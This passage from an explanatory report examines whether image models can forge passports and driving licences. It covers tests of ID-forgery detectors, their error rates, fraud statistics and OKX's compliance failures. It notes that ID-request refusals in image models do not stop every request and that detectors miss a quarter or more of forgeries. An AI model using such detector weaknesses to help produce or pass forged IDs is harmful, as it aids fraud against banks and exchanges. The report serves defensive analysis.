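Finally, the exchange could ask the issuing authority whether it has a record of the passport. It would have none for Hale. But if the forger had used a real person's details, the authority might confirm them, and the exchange would still not know whether the picture was genuine or who had sent it. Resistant AI complained in 2024 that identity checks had for years been moving towards database lookups at the expense of examining documents. The company has a commercial interest in that complaint because it sells document examination, but a lookup alone could miss a forgery that uses a real person's details.

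### What image models can produce

OnlyFake mainly used templates, so its success doesn't show whether a generative image model could forge a passport. Vinogradov examined that question in January 2026 by trying publicly available models, including Stable Diffusion, Flux, Qwen and Nano Banana, and inspecting their pictures as a document examiner would.

Models that worked only from a written description produced unreadable text and deformed fingers, and several put bears on California driving licences, probably because the state flag has one. When Vinogradov supplied an image of a document, the models could reproduce its general appearance, but they smoothed away fine security patterns, distorted small letters and sometimes spoiled parts he hadn't asked them to change. He concluded that people may be overestimating the risk of AI forgeries that could withstand forensic examination.

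Such pictures might still pass an online check. Vinogradov relied on his own expert judgement and didn't submit the images to a working identity-check system. He also warned that blur, poor lighting and compression can hide the details an examiner needs, in both genuine and fake documents. Firms that accept poor photos therefore lose much of the benefit of expert review. The safeguards he lists include a minimum image resolution.

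By July 2026, Das and colleagues had tested how well models fill in text fields on IDs. In 200 attempts, the models produced correct characters in 98 per cent of the English fields, but only 12 per cent of the Chinese ones and 6 per cent of the Bengali ones. Resistant AI had named text as a major weakness of image models in May 2024, but that no longer seems to be true for short English fields. Filling in one field is still much easier than generating a whole passport.

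People have already used general-purpose AI to forge IDs. Das and colleagues cite a 2025 public demonstration in Bengaluru where a model produced highly realistic copies of two kinds of Indian identity card. They also cite reports that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, used generative AI to forge South Korean military IDs for deceptive emails. These cases show that the forged pictures can look convincing to people, but not that any of them passed a bank's identity check.

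A company that runs an image model on its own servers can make it refuse requests for IDs. It has much less control once people can download the model and run it themselves, as they can with Stable Diffusion. The Bengaluru demonstration also suggests that refusals, where companies have introduced them, don't stop every request.

Some companies mark the images their models produce, either visibly or with data attached to the file. Das and colleagues advise against relying on these marks, because they can be lost when a file changes format and the firm receiving it may not check for them. A picture made entirely from a template also has no such mark, since no image model produced it.

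### How well does software detect forged IDs?

Das and colleagues tested nine publicly available detectors on forgeries that were new to all of them. They used generative editing to make 140 fake cards, printed them on plastic and photographed each with four devices. They also included 136 photos of genuine documents. Four of the detectors were general-purpose AI models from OpenAI and Google, which the researchers asked to judge whether each document was authentic. The other five were research models trained on images of IDs.

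| Detector | Forgeries accepted | Genuine documents rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.1% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.7% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 17.6% |
| Five models trained on IDs | 25.0–32.1% | 32.4–82.4% |

Even in the best result in the middle column, nearly a quarter of the forgeries got through. A firm could make its detector stricter, but it would then reject more honest customers. When set to accept only 1 per cent of forgeries, all nine detectors rejected more than 70 per cent of the genuine documents, which would be unworkable for any exchange.

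The error rates in the table would also cause trouble because most customers are honest. Suppose 100 of an exchange's 10,000 applicants send forgeries. At GPT-5's rates, the exchange would accept 37 of the forgeries and reject about 580 genuine documents. Roughly nine in ten rejections would be mistakes, and the exchange would have to correct them by hand or lose those customers.

These figures probably understate what the best commercial systems can do. The general-purpose models were not the newest available, and Das and colleagues report that in earlier competitions, models trained on companies' large private collections of IDs clearly beat those trained on public data. But outsiders can't examine those collections, so they have to trust much of what vendors say about how well their systems perform.

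The researchers printed their forgeries, so their test is also of little use for judging digital pictures like OnlyFake's. Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing such pictures in *FantasyID*. They designed imitation IDs, printed and photographed them, and then altered the photos with generative tools. Leading forgery detectors struggled to spot the changes. Das and colleagues put the detectors' average error rate on swapped faces at roughly 37 to 58 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. In DeepID, a 2025 competition on digital forgeries of IDs, no team's software could reliably locate one particular type of altered text.

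Comparing many documents seems more promising. Das and colleagues describe a system that grouped 20,448 Canadian IDs by visual similarity and found 276 frauds. Existing detectors had missed 222 of them. Those were physical fakes, but the result supports Resistant AI's advice to look for features that recur across documents. The company also recommends checking for repeated patterns in the devices customers use and in how they move through an application. Such patterns could expose someone opening accounts in bulk even if every picture were flawless.

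### How new was the threat?

Cox wrote in February 2024 that OnlyFake was "radically disrupting" the market for fake identities. By November 2026 he had made the broader claim that it had threatened the entire idea of KYC. His purchases and his single success at OKX support the first claim better than the second, because a $15 picture is a serious problem for firms that accept pictures as proof of identity, but not for those that require reading the ID's chip.

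In his Fortune column, Roberts expected bots with convincing fake IDs to swamp banks and exchanges with account applications. He was writing the day after Cox's article appeared and had no separate evidence that this was happening. He also acknowledged that counterfeiting was an old problem and expected defenders to catch up eventually.

Resistant AI replied that OnlyFake "wasn't unique or new". It said that "hundreds, if not thousands" of similar sites existed and that anyone could find them with an ordinary search engine. That estimate is imprecise, but the company had documented many of the sites in its white paper. The US case against Zahid Hasan, the alleged template seller, gives the argument some support from outside the industry, as does Vinogradov's examination of sample images from VerifTools, in which he found a fixed set of templates and traces of ordinary editing software.

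Resistant AI disagreed with Cox about how original OnlyFake was, and it had the better evidence on that point. They disagreed much less about the danger, because Resistant AI still regarded the site as an escalation.

OKX called forged IDs an industry-wide issue and told Benzinga that exchanges use outside vendors to screen documents. OKX gave no figures, but the claim is plausible because a flaw in one vendor's checks can affect all its clients. The claim doesn't show whether OKX was more or less careful than its competitors.

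### Did the wave of fraud arrive?

Das and colleagues report that the FBI and the US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, issued alerts in 2024 about criminals using generative AI to alter or fabricate documents such as driving licences for bank, cheque and loan fraud. The alerts confirm that this happens but don't establish how often.

Das and colleagues also cite more than 22,000 complaints of AI-related cybercrime in 2025, with losses above $800 million, or about $36,000 per complaint. The total doesn't separate forged documents from other uses of AI, such as voice cloning. It could also miss many successful forgeries, because an exchange that accepts Hale's passport may never learn that he doesn't exist, and so never file a complaint.

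Broader estimates include too much. The survey puts the cost of US identity fraud in 2024 at about $27 billion, with 18 million victims, but much identity fraud requires no forged document. None of these figures isolates AI-made IDs, so they can't show whether Roberts was right. Even a firm that catches a forgery may not be able to tell whether it came from an image model or a template.

### What changed at OKX

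Former OKX employees described tighter checks, the only reported change that anyone has linked directly to Cox's test. Antipov doesn't say what the checks involved. OKX was also changing its compliance practices for other reasons, so it is hard to know how much Cox's test contributed.

On 24 February 2025 the company behind OKX pleaded guilty in New York to operating an unlicensed money transmitting business. It agreed to forfeit $420.3 million and pay a fine of about $84.4 million, according to *OKX Pleads Guilty To Violating U.S. Anti-Money Laundering Laws*, an announcement by the prosecutors' office that later charged Nazarenko. Prosecutors said that OKX had served American customers while knowingly ignoring its legal duties, and that criminals and others had moved more than $5 billion in suspicious funds and criminal proceeds through the exchange.

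The single charge against OKX concerned its missing licence, and its lawyer, David Meister, stressed that the settlement contained "absolutely no charges of money laundering" (Claims Journal, 2025). But the law that required OKX to register also required it to have an effective KYC programme, and much of the prosecutors' statement describes how it failed to run one.

Prosecutors described customers opening OKX accounts with much less than a forged document image, and did not mention such images or Cox's test. In April 2023 an OKX employee advised a potential American customer to claim another nationality and enter "random numbers for the ID number". At the time, OKX wasn't verifying the information customers provided when they opened trading accounts, so a customer could apparently get an account without a forged passport like those OnlyFake sold for $15.

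Whatever document check Cox passed in February 2024 had therefore probably been required for less than a year. OKX hired an outside compliance consultant in early 2024, and around the same time it stopped letting customers trade through brokers who concealed their identities. The consultant, whom OKX must keep until February 2027, was hired to help keep Americans off the exchange, not to catch forged passports. Still, these steps show that OKX had reasons to tighten its checks apart from Cox's reporting.

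Malta's regulator also fined OKX €1.1 million in April 2025 for breaching anti-money-laundering rules in 2023, according to ForkLog. The exchange's chief executive acknowledged that more cautious controls could mean extra requests for customers who had done nothing wrong. He said some might feel that OKX was asking them to prove that "your father is your father".
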